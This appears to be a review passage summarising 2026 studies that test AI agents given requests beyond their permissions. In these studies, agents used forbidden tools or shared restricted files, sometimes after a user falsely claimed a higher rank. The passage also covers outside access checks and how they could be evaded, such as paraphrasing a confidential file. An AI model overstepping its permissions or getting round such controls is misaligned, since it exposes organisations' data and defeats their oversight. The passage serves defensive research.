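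### Tests with a misbehaving user

A few studies include users who ask for things they shouldn't. The closest test, *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), gave agents requests for tools outside their role. In a quarter of the 200 tasks, the user claimed a higher rank, for example posing as the chief financial officer to obtain a refund. The three models, all fairly small, chose a forbidden tool in 48.5 to 68.5 per cent of tasks. When their instructions listed the permitted tools, they still did so in 4 to 37 per cent.

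Uppala then placed a program between the agent and the tool servers that removed forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, and checked each call again. The rate fell to zero by design, because the model could not choose a tool it was never offered. The rates without the program are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the test forced the models to choose a tool in every task. The program checks the agent's role, so an employee who shares an agent with colleagues who have more access would get the same tools as they do.

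*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger models on 135 pairs of scenarios. In a third of the pairs, an authorised user and an unauthorised user made the same request. The other pairs concerned instructions in documents. When given full information about permissions and sources, the models got both halves right in 49 per cent of all pairs. The researchers calculated that a perfect outside check would raise this to 63 per cent. The check would block every unauthorised call, but it couldn't make a model carry out the legitimate requests it had failed to complete.

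*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes employees who push an agent towards actions that company policy forbids. A gateway stops any mistaken action from taking effect and records what the agent attempted, so the benchmark measures the model's behaviour rather than how well a company's own controls would work.

These three studies concern requests that go beyond what the user or agent is allowed to do. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) is closer to the case of an employee who has legitimate access. In one example, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is restricted to HR staff and managers, but the user doesn't know this and the model can't see the restriction. Five models each carried out between 54 and 59 of 60 such violations.

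Wu and Gong's outside check, Sentinel, has access to company records of who may receive each document. It judged 93.0 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 68.8 per cent for a filter that looked only at the content. Sentinel would block the same request from a dishonest employee for the same reason. But Wu and Gong assume that users act in good faith, so nobody in their test tried to get around the check, for instance by paraphrasing a confidential file before sending it. They also gave Sentinel complete and accurate records, which few companies have.

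As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of any control against an employee who deliberately uses an agent to take records that their own account is allowed to open. Such a test would need people to play honest and dishonest staff with the same job and access. It would have to report how much data the dishonest staff got out and how often the control interrupted the honest staff, because an organisation would soon switch off a control that prevented theft by stopping everyone's work.
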